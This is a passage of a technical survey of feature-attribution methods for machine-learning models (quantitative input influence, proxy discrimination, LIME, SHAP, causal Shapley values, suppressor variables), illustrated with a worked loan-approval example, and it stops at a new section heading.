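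The replacement values come from real people's records, so a published report could reveal something about those people. Adding a little random noise to the scores limits this risk, and for most scores the noise is negligible. It matters more for gaps involving small groups. For a racial category with 271 people in the adult data, the noise exceeded 0.005 13 per cent of the time. Datta and colleagues considered a score no longer useful at that level of noise.

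### Zero influence and discrimination

A lender whose model does not take gender as an input can truthfully report that gender has zero influence, even if the model treats women worse by relying on features that stand in for gender. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing protected attributes is ineffective because a name on a CV or a person's browsing history can reveal them.

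Datta and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their original paper. They recommend measuring each input's influence on the gap between groups, as they did with marital status, and describe QII as a diagnostic tool that does not define fairness. Whether a proxy is acceptable depends on the task. Most people accept standardised test scores in university admissions, for example, although the scores may be proxies for several protected attributes.

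They also state that a feature with a high influence on the gap is a proxy, meaning it is associated with the protected attribute. This is often true, but not always. Suppose two features are independent coin flips, women are the people whose flips differ, and the model approves only people whose flips match. Replacing either feature removes the gap, even though neither feature is associated with being a woman on its own.

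A more troubling case has no gap in approval rates to explain. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that uses ZIP codes in place of race to favour white applicants. To hide this, the bank also offers loans to people who have shown little interest and are unlikely to accept. Suppose half of every group is keen to borrow, and the bank approves the keen applicants from white areas and the reluctant ones from black areas. It then approves 50 per cent of each group. Replacing the ZIP codes leaves the rates equal, so the ZIP code has no influence on the gap, even though the bank has turned down every black applicant who wanted a loan.

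### Proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues respond by looking inside the model. They split its program into an intermediate calculation and the rest of the program, which uses the result. A model has proxy use of race if some intermediate calculation meets two conditions:

1. **Association:** its result is strongly associated with race.
2. **Influence:** replacing its result with that of a randomly chosen person often changes the decision.

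The second condition is QII applied to a part of the program instead of an input. For the first, with P as the intermediate result and Z as the protected attribute, they use

d(P, Z) = 1 − (H(P|Z) + H(Z|P)) / H(P, Z)

Here H(P|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about P once Z is known, and H(P, Z) is the uncertainty about P and Z together. The measure is 1 if P and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. In the bank's program, the test for a white ZIP code would have an association of 1 if the areas were completely segregated. If the two groups were also equally large, the test's influence would be 1/2.

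The association has to work in both directions. With enough inputs, one can predict almost anyone's race or sex, so a one-way rule would prohibit most models. For example, if a bank lends in one white area and one black area, the ZIP code reveals race but the bank's criterion does not, so the definition permits the criterion.

The definition looks inside the program, so it lacks implementation invariance, meaning that two programs that compute the same function can get different verdicts. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can have four properties that seem reasonable. One model that illustrates the conflict outputs 1 when an applicant's recorded gender differs from the gender her first name suggests, in a population where the two always agree. The model depends on gender, so it should count as using gender. If it infers gender from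 the name instead of reading the gender field, it should still count. But it then compares the name with itself and outputs 0 for everyone, so it uses no input. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) similarly shows that where background knowledge makes one variable a proxy for another, two decision processes can be equivalent given that knowledge and still differ in whether they count as biased.

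When Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues trained a decision tree on the adult data without gender, the tree's first test was of relationship status, which usually reveals gender because two of its values are "husband" and "wife". Their repair procedure searches for the least damaging change that brings a proxy's association or influence below a chosen threshold. In this tree, it kept the relationship test but replaced a later test of education with a constant, which made the relationship test much less influential.

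A person has to decide which proxies need repair. Unemployment may be correlated with gender, for instance, but a lender could defend its use as a business necessity. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), applies the same definition to privacy. The retailer Target was criticized in 2012 for predicting from purchases which customers were pregnant and advertising baby products to them. Nobody can stop a company with detailed records from being able to make such predictions, so the paper requires only that the company's decisions do not depend on them.

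The method needs the model's code and data on the protected attribute, and a developer can evade it by writing the program differently. It can also miss a proxy made up of many weak parts. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) solve this last problem for linear models by searching all combinations of the model's terms, where each term can count fully, partly or not at all. They measure a combination's association by its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence by the ratio of its variance to the output's variance.

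They trained a model to predict rates of violent crime in US communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The single input most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked inputs one by one would have underestimated how well the model could reconstruct race. By contrast, they found only weak proxies in their linear copy of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Gang membership accounted for much of what they found there.

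Lenders often screen features before training a model. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues that the usual measures of average association can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. His test looks for the most revealing value of each feature. In simulated data, a value held by 1 per cent of people could make group membership 92 per cent likely while the feature's correlation with the group was only 0.19. On the adult data, the test flagged "husband" and "wife" as proxies for being male and female respectively.

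Such a test never runs a model, so it cannot show how a model uses the flagged features. In the 2016 classifier, the relationship field, which contains "husband" and "wife", was the feature whose use narrowed the gap between the sexes.

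## Why the four methods disagree on the same prediction

The four methods give the loan applicant's features different scores for the same approval. Her income and her guarantor have the same role in the formula, so one column covers both.

| Method | Version | Income and guarantor, each |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Plain slope | 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Basic rule | 0 |
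| Layer-wise relevance propagation | α = 1, β = 0, network with two ReLU units | 1/2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | α = 1, β = 0, network with one ReLU unit | 0 |
| LIME | Equal sample weights | 1/2 |
| LIME | Sample weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for none, one and both off | 0.2 |
| Quantitative input influence | One input replaced alone | 0 |
| Quantitative input influence | Shapley value | 1/8 |

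The postcode's attribution is 0 in every row, so the methods agree that the model does not use it. They disagree on whether the other two features matter for this applicant, and by how much.

### Agreement on a linear model

Some disagreements are only differences in scale. An example is the model f = 2x1 + 5x2 for a case with x1 = 4 and x2 = 1, when x1 averages 1 and x2 averages 2 in the data.

| Method | x1 | x2 | What it computes |
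|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 2 | 5 | Weight |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 8 | 5 | Weight × value |
| LIME, with missing features set to zero | 8 | 5 | Weight × value |
| Quantitative input influence | 6 | −5 | Weight × distance from the average |

Sensitivity analysis ranks x2 first, while the other methods rank x1 first. Influence also gives x2 a negative score because x2 is below its average. But anyone who knows the input and the averages can convert one row into another. Dividing 8 and 5 by the feature values gives 2 and 5, and so does dividing the influence scores, 6 and −5, by the features' differences from their averages.

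The scores for the loan applicant can't be converted this way. The model has a slope of 1 below the cap and 0 above it, so each method's scores depend on which part of the function it uses. Researchers have interpreted this kind of disagreement in two ways.

### The case for a single answer

On the first view, most of the methods are imperfect attempts to calculate the same thing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a class of additive methods, which explain a prediction with a sum:

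g(z′) = φ0 + φ1z′1 + ... + φMz′M

Here z′i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, φi is the feature's score, and φ0 is a constant. LIME's surrogate has exactly this form. Lundberg and Lee also include two of the other methods in the class: relevance propagation, with zero standing for a missing input, and the Shapley version of quantitative input influence. Sensitivity analysis is not among the six methods they include.

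Lundberg and Lee propose three properties. Local accuracy requires the constant and the scores to add up to the model's output. Missingness gives a missing feature a score of zero. Consistency applies Young's strong monotonicity to a change in the model, so a feature whose contributions do not fall after the change must not get a lower score. Building on Young's proof, they show that only Shapley values have all three properties. They call their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

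In the loan example, LIME's equal-weight surrogate violates local accuracy because it gives the applicant 1.25 instead of 1. Relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0 violates consistency. Every feature makes the same contributions in both versions of the lender's network, so income should get the same score in both, but it gets 1/2 in one and 0 in the other.

LIME needs only different sample weights to return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee remove the penalty on complexity and weight each altered input by

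π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where s is the number of features present and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are missing, which forces the surrogate to match the model at both extremes. For the loan applicant, with zero as the baseline, the constant must then be 0 and the scores must add up to 1, so income and the guarantor get 1/2 each.

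LIME's equal weights also gave 1/2, but equal weights and Shapley weights give different results with more features. If any one of three features were enough for the full score, equal weights would give each feature 1/4, while the Shapley weights, which Lundberg and Lee use in Kernel SHAP, would give each 1/3.

The Shapley weights also change what "local" means. LIME's usual weights shrink as more features go missing. With ten features, Shapley weighting gives an input missing nine of them the same weight as an input missing one, and 70 times the weight of an input missing five. The surrogate therefore has to fit both nearly blank inputs and inputs close to the original.

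Uniqueness also depends on what replaces a missing feature, which the three properties do not specify. The applicant's income has a Shapley value of 1/2 if zero replaces it and 1/8 if a random value does, and both sets of scores satisfy all three properties. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about SHAP in general, and cite Sundararajan and Najmi, who catalogue four kinds of Shapley value that disagree even on simple models. Lundberg and Lee define a missing feature's effect by the conditional value, then approximate it by treating the features as independent.

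The three properties are also relevant only if a user wants to divide up the output. Someone who wants to know the effect of a slightly lower income doesn't need scores that add up to 1. The theorem therefore shows which shares satisfy the properties, but gives no reason to prefer shares to slopes.

### Different neighbourhoods

The second view is that the methods answer different questions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the complex one, but over different sets of altered inputs and with different measures of error. Six of the eight are:

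| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain slope | Tiny random changes to the features | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | All features shrunk together, very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | All features shrunk together, by any amount down to zero | Slopes |
| LIME | Random sets of features switched off, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
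| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

SmoothGrad computes each feature's average slope over many altered inputs. These averages are the best weights for a linear model that has to match the slopes at those inputs, if the error is the average squared difference.

The eight methods do not include relevance propagation or quantitative input influence, but they do include close relatives of both. Gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic propagation rule in a ReLU network, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which quantitative input influence also uses. The propagation rule with α = 1 and β = 0 cannot fit the scheme, because its scores depend on how the network is built and the scheme uses only the function that the model computes.

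Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. Then for any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. This follows because every linear model has an error of at least d on some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do.

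For the loan model, d is 1/4, measured as the plain difference in scores. No linear model does better. For any linear model, the errors for "neither" and "both" minus the errors for "income only" and "guarantor only" always total 1, because the weights cancel, so at least one of the four errors has a size of 1/4 or more. A linear model with zero slopes and a constant of 1 matches the loan model exactly around the applicant but is off by 1 for someone with neither feature. LIME's equal-weight surrogate is off by exactly 1/4 for all four combinations.

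The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails could be far from any input a user cares about, and if the model is linear, d is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues also point out that once someone has chosen the neighbourhood and the measure of error, the best explanation is the one that minimises that error. The theorem therefore does not make all explanations equally good.

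One study compared attribution methods on networks that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and on credit data with 24 features. For 100 test cases, it altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. The way an evaluator alters the inputs can therefore determine which method scores best.

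Han and colleagues nevertheless suggest choosing a method that recovers the complex model's weights when that model is itself linear. With continuous features, plain slopes and SmoothGrad pass this test, while the methods that switch features off return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Switching off fails more seriously in their example of sin(πx), which is 0 at both x = 2 and x = 0. Switching x off therefore changes nothing, although the slope at 2 is π.

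The sine example shows a real weakness, but failing to recover the weights is less serious, because the weights are the right answer only if relevance means slope. A user who asks how much each feature contributed wants weight times value, or weight times distance from a baseline.

### Five choices

Sarpong and Commey's survey, from July 2026, extends the second view to relevance propagation and quantitative input influence. They describe an attribution by up to five choices:

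1. The value function determines what it means for a feature to be absent.
2. The reference is the input, or distribution of inputs, used for comparison.
3. The path is the route from the reference to the actual input, as in integrated gradients.
4. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as local, as in LIME.
5. The conservation rule determines how a network's output is passed back through its layers, as in relevance propagation.

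They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices alongside published attributions. They also state that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution, and otherwise reflects differences in those choices.

This warning against treating disagreement as a sign that one method is broken is useful, but it goes too far. For the loan applicant, a slope of 0 and an integrated-gradients score of 1/2 together show that income has had an effect and that small changes no longer matter, while neither score alone shows both. On a linear model, rescaling would remove the difference between the two methods, so any difference that remains is evidence that the model is nonlinear between the baseline and the input.

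### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing explanations, the data scientists looked mainly at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods.

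Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both. The last two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

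In the linear example above, sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation have a feature agreement of 1 for the top two features but a rank agreement of 0. Relevance propagation and quantitative input influence have a rank agreement of 1 but a sign agreement of 1/2.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. One model was a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues' account predicts this split. The rank correlation was negative for several defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

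Agreement was lower for a classifier of news articles, with rank agreement on the 11 highest-scoring words below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, agreement depended on what was scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole image segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Random variation is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations settled or used far more than earlier work recommended. They suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity. Scale must also account for some of it, since the methods disagreed even on logistic regression, where the raw score is linear.

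These figures are from 2022 and do not cover relevance propagation. Higgs and colleagues included it in their Lorenz experiment in August 2026 and found a similar division in a network with almost perfect forecasts, so high accuracy does not make the methods agree.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky in an audit, because an explanation that reveals a dependence the auditor does not expect will look wrong.

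The paper reports that 86 per cent of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. This figure is based on only 14 participants, those who said they met such disagreements in their daily work.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree more. This could make the scores less confusing for users, but agreement produced by this training is not independent evidence that the scores are right.

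### When the explainer has something to gain

A developer debugging her own model can learn from the differences between methods, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it has a different incentive. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the freedom to choose an explanation then becomes a way to avoid scrutiny. The bank can choose the method, its settings and the reference data, as well as which of several about equally accurate models to use. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.

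The loan model shows how much the reference data can change an attribution. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with neither a sufficient income nor a guarantor. If it compares her with people who have a sufficient income but no guarantor, the Shapley values are −1 for income and 0 for the guarantor. If it compares her with people who have a guarantor but not a sufficient income, the values are 0 for income and −1 for the guarantor. Both explanations are correct and satisfy Lundberg and Lee's three properties, so the lender can attribute the refusal entirely to either feature by choosing the comparison group.

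Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an outside examiner could police this. Even to check that the explanations relate to the model, she must be able to run the model on inputs of her choice. But if she can do that, she can test it for discrimination directly and does not need the bank's explanations. With full access to the code, she could detect deliberate tampering but could not determine which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

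The best reply is that a regulator could make the choices instead of the bank, for example by requiring Shapley values with replacement values drawn at random from all applicants. Han and colleagues' argument supports this, since fixing the neighbourhood and the measure of error determines the best explanation. The lender above could no longer choose a convenient comparison group. It could still choose between models, but models that respond differently to a change in an applicant's income ought to have different explanations.

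Specifying the method may not be enough, however. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation of a complex model reveals nothing definite about its decision function unless the developer also asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. Without that assurance, a score of 1/2 for one applicant's income is compatible with almost any score for someone who earns slightly less. A regulator would therefore also have to demand the assurance and test it by running the model.

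Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but they object to letting the bank design and run such tests. An examiner who replaces applicants' incomes at random and counts how many decisions change is measuring quantitative input influence, but with a reference population she chose herself.

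## Correlated inputs and what should replace a missing one

A regulator who tells lenders to replace missing values at random must also decide whose values to use. Suppose a program removes an applicant's age but keeps the fact that she has grandchildren. It could replace her age with that of any applicant, or only with that of another grandmother. The first option will sometimes produce a teenage grandmother, an example from *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). The choice matters only when features are dependent, as they usually are in real data.

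### Two ways to fill the gap

Let S be the features that keep their actual values, written x_S, and let R be the remaining features. The interventional value, which quantitative input influence uses, draws the remaining features from the whole population, whatever the fixed values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The conditional value draws them only from cases that share the fixed values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

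Either function can go into the formula for Shapley values, and the scores satisfy completeness in both cases.

In the lender's data, where the postcode always equals income, the two functions differ in a single row for the loan applicant:

| Features fixed at 1 | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode | 3/4 | 1 |
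| Any two, or all three | 1 | 1 |

Fixing the postcode reveals the applicant's income, so it raises the conditional value to 1 even though the model doesn't use the postcode. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole rise of 1/4. Each feature comes first in a third of all orders, so each has a conditional Shapley value of 1/12. The interventional Shapley values are 1/8 for income, 1/8 for the guarantor and 0 for the postcode.

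The guarantor's score falls by a third in the switch, even though the guarantor has no connection with the postcode. If the analyst had left the postcode off her list of features, income and the guarantor would each have had a conditional value of 1/8. So conditional scores depend on which unused features the analyst lists.

### The case for setting inputs independently

Lundberg and Lee used the interventional value only as an approximation to the conditional value. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional value is the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional value more accurately is a mistake.

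Their argument relies on the distinction between observing a value and setting it, which Judea Pearl made central to the study of causality. Observing that an applicant lives in the postcode is evidence about her income, but typing the postcode into the form is not, because the typist chose the value. Anyone who runs a program can set its inputs in any combination. Setting some inputs leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, so averaging the output over that distribution gives exactly the interventional value.

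Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model even simpler than the lender's, f = x1, where x2 is always a copy of x1. If both equal 1, each gets a conditional Shapley value of 1/4. This is consistent with the dummy property, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to v, not to every feature that f ignores. Fixing x2 changes the conditional value because x2 reveals x1, so Shapley's theorem doesn't rule out crediting a feature that the model ignores.

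They also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and measured how far each kind of Shapley value was from the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Interventional values came closer, which was to be expected because this formula gives the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

### The objection from inputs that never occur

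Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead took the conditional Shapley values as the truth and found that Kernel SHAP, which draws missing features independently, was often far from them. In one simulation with ten skewed and correlated features, Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.18, and their best method reduced it to 0.20. Neither this result nor the one from Janzing and colleagues can settle the dispute, because both groups measured error as distance from the value they already preferred.

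Aas and colleagues do show how much the choice can matter. They explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that lowered her predicted risk the most according to Kernel SHAP was the one that raised it the most according to their own method.

Conditional values are also harder to compute. With continuous features, hardly any training case shares the exact values the analyst has fixed. Aas and colleagues either assume a convenient distribution, such as the normal, or use the closest training cases, giving nearer ones more weight. Both approaches add a second model, one of how the features are related, and its errors will affect the explanation.

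Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give a reason to accept this cost. Interventional values are computed by splicing records together, so a handwritten digit may keep some of its own pixels and take the rest from a different digit. The model was not trained on such inputs and may behave erratically on them. Frye and colleagues add that relying on unrealistic inputs can hide what a model really depends on.

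Three versions of the lender's model produce identical scores for each applicant in the data, because income and postcode always agree there.

| Model | Interventional: income, guarantor, postcode | Conditional: income, guarantor, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 1/8, 1/8, 0 | 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 |
| min(1, x3 + x2) | 0, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) + 10(x3 − x1) | −4⅞, 1/8, 5 | 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 |

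Conditional values are always the same for models that agree on all real cases. Frye and colleagues count this as a strength, because such models treat real people identically and so have the same biases. It is also a serious limitation for an auditor, who cannot tell from conditional values that the first lender uses applicants' incomes and the second uses their postcodes.

The third model supports the objection. Its interventional scores for income and postcode are large, and correctly so, because editing the postcode field alone moves the output by 10. But as long as income and postcode stay linked, the extra term is zero for every applicant the lender sees. An applicant who reads that her postcode contributed 5 to a score of 1 has learned about a part of the function that doesn't affect her score.

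Frye and colleagues also tested the two values on a task where they knew why each case was unusual. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features read the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, a common type of outlier detector, separated the two kinds perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. Interventional values were wrong a quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most. Conditional values were wrong much less often.

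Splicing caused the errors. A record made half from a case that reads 0 and half from a case that reads 1 is itself an outlier, so the analyst compares one outlier with many artificial ones. The forest does flag those artificial cases, so the interventional scores may still describe the forest accurately. But an analyst would normally want to know how this case differs from real ones, and the scores are a poor guide to that.

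Some people do consider unrealistic inputs relevant. *Rational Shapley Values* notes that once a model is in use, regulators may want to know how it behaves in many hypothetical cases, including ones unlike the data. Correlations also change. If the lender opens a branch in a town where rich and poor share a postcode, it will start to receive kinds of records that never occurred before, and the three models above will begin to disagree.

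### True to the model or true to the data

To settle the debate, Chen and colleagues proposed using interventional values to understand a particular model and conditional values to understand the data. Two of their experiments show the practical difference.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by one of the two kinds of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting from the top. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount that this replacement removes from the output. Still, the experiment shows that the other ranking would lead some applicants to change fields that have little or no effect on the result.

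The second experiment used a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on records of 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model's inputs included waist circumference but not body mass index. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional attribution gave it credit and the other features' scores shrank. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, but add that simply checking correlations could do the same.

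Frye and colleagues' results support Chen's description of conditional values. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains matched the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data. Conditional values can thus approximate how useful a feature would be to a newly trained model, but that doesn't show whether the existing model uses it.

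Someone who wants to learn about the data may not need conditional values. In the cancer simulation where 40 genes determined a drug response, Chen and colleagues also tried the elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Interventional values for this model recovered more of the true genes than those for the sparse model, and did about as well as conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

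*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both choices bring serious problems, since conditional values require a further model of how the features are related and interventional values take the original model outside its training distribution. This is a fair criticism of Shapley values as a general measure of importance, but conditional values have the worse problem when the aim is to find what the model's output causally depends on. They can credit a feature that the model never uses, and more data will not correct this. Interventional values give such a feature zero, but they average over outputs that may not matter. An auditor can partly check for this by looking at the spliced records and seeing whether the score depends on the strangest of them.

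### Adding causes among the inputs

Moving to a richer area might change an applicant's income as well as her postcode. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, want explanations to include such effects. They therefore drop the separation between a person's real features and the values in the form, and use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means that somebody sets the features in the world and the remaining features respond to the change. Calculating it requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others. The score then splits into a direct effect, which the feature has on the output while the distribution of the others stays the same, and an indirect effect, which passes through the others.

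Heskes and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, where the season affects the temperature. Suppose that the temperature averages 11 degrees over the year, 5 in winter and 15 in autumn, and that the model adds 10 rentals for each degree. It then predicts 20 rentals above average for both a 13-degree day in winter and a 13-degree day in autumn.

| Shapley values | Winter day: season, temperature | Autumn day: season, temperature |
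|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, +20 | 0, +20 |
| Causal, all orders | −30, +50 | +20, 0 |
| Causal, season always first | −60, +80 | +40, −20 |

The interventional explanation is the same for both days. The causal explanations differ because 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain events, because people compare what happened with what would have been normal. The researchers leave open whether the season should always come first.

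Conditional values would match the second row here only because the season affects the temperature. Heskes and colleagues reverse the roles with a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores the temperature. A conditional value still gives the temperature credit, since a warm day suggests summer, but a causal Shapley value gives it none, because warming the air does not change the season.

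*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the arrows of the causal graph instead of scoring the features directly. An arrow leads from each cause to each of its effects, including the model's output. The method, DAG-SHAP, fixes the value passed along one arrow at a time, in every order that respects the direction of causation, and averages the changes in the output. A feature's score is the sum over the arrows that leave it. This is meant to credit a feature only with what it contributes itself, and to credit its causes with anything it inherited from them.

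They demonstrate the method on Y = max(X1, X2), where X1 lies between 0 and 1 and X2 equals X1 plus an independent amount between 0 and 1. For X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, they report causal Shapley values of 3/4 for X1 and 5/4 for X2, and DAG-SHAP scores of 3/2 for X1 and 1/2 for X2. They call the causal Shapley values misleading because X1 affects the output both directly and through X2, and so should get more credit.

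But the figures mix two baselines. The calculation starts from an output of 0, as if both features were 0, while the later steps draw X2's independent part at random. Sun and colleagues' own definition starts from the average output, which is 1. With that starting point, the causal Shapley values are 1/4 for X1 and 3/4 for X2, and DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each. So DAG-SHAP moves credit from X2 to its cause, X1, but the example does not show that X1 should get the larger share.

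The loan model shows how far these methods are from measuring what a model uses. Income might determine where people live, or living in the postcode might determine their income, perhaps because the employers are there. The model and the data are the same in both cases.

| Method | Assumed cause | Income | Guarantor | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | None needed | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
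| Conditional | None needed | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Causal Shapley | Income determines postcode | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley | Postcode determines income | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| DAG-SHAP | Income determines postcode | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| DAG-SHAP | Postcode determines income | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

In the last row, income gets no credit although the model uses it, and most of the credit goes to a feature the model doesn't use. This can be a sensible explanation of why people in one part of town get loans, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know which fields the model uses. Its reliability also depends on the assumption about the town.

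Users often have no causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates one from the data with the PC algorithm, which looks for pairs of features that become independent once other features are known. This often leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined. For income and postcode, which always agree, one cannot tell from the data which is the cause. Causal SHAP also multiplies each feature's score by the estimated strength of its effect on the real-world target, so a feature with no causal path to the target gets zero. An auditor should be wary of that step, because she needs to find out whether the model relies on features that are merely correlated with the target, and the method is designed to reduce those features' scores.

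### Suppressor variables

Correlated inputs also cause trouble when the model uses all of them. Imagine two sensors. The first records a signal plus background noise, and the second records only the noise:

x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise, f = x1 − x2

The model subtracts the noise and recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. It is independent of the signal, so it can't predict the target on its own, but the model can't recover the signal exactly without it. Stefan Haufe and colleagues have raised this problem for models of brain recordings, where a researcher may take a large weight on a sensor as a sign of brain activity there.

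Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, so that x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the output is 1. For the Shapley values, suppose also that signal and noise are independent and follow the same distribution, with an average of zero.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, with its sign | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 5/4 | −1/4 |

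One can read the −2 as a false explanation. If a model for medical scans worked like this, a doctor who saw strong negative relevance on one region might look there for evidence against the disease and find none. One can also read the −2 as a true statement about the model, since raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by 1. An engineer would want to know that the output would jump from 1 to 3 if the second sensor failed and returned 0.

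Conditional values do not support the first reading either, because they still give x2 −1/4. Given only that x1 is 3, the best guess for the signal is 3/2. Learning that the noise is 2 lowers the estimate to 1, so x2 is informative once x1 is known. Only a score based on each feature's separate association with the target would give x2 zero, and that score would miss the dependence altogether. A benchmark that counts any relevance on a suppressor as an error has the same problem. It tests whether a method finds features that are informative by themselves, and it penalises a method for correctly reporting what the model uses.

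Frye and colleagues describe a related case with a severity score, a treatment and a risk of death. Sicker patients get more intensive treatment, so treatment is correlated with death, but among equally sick patients it slightly lowers the risk. If a model has learned this, raising the treatment input while holding severity fixed lowers the predicted risk. For a patient on intensive treatment, the interventional score for treatment is therefore negative, while the conditional score can be positive because the treatment is a sign of severe illness. Using the positive score to decide on treatment would be a dangerous mistake.

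### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

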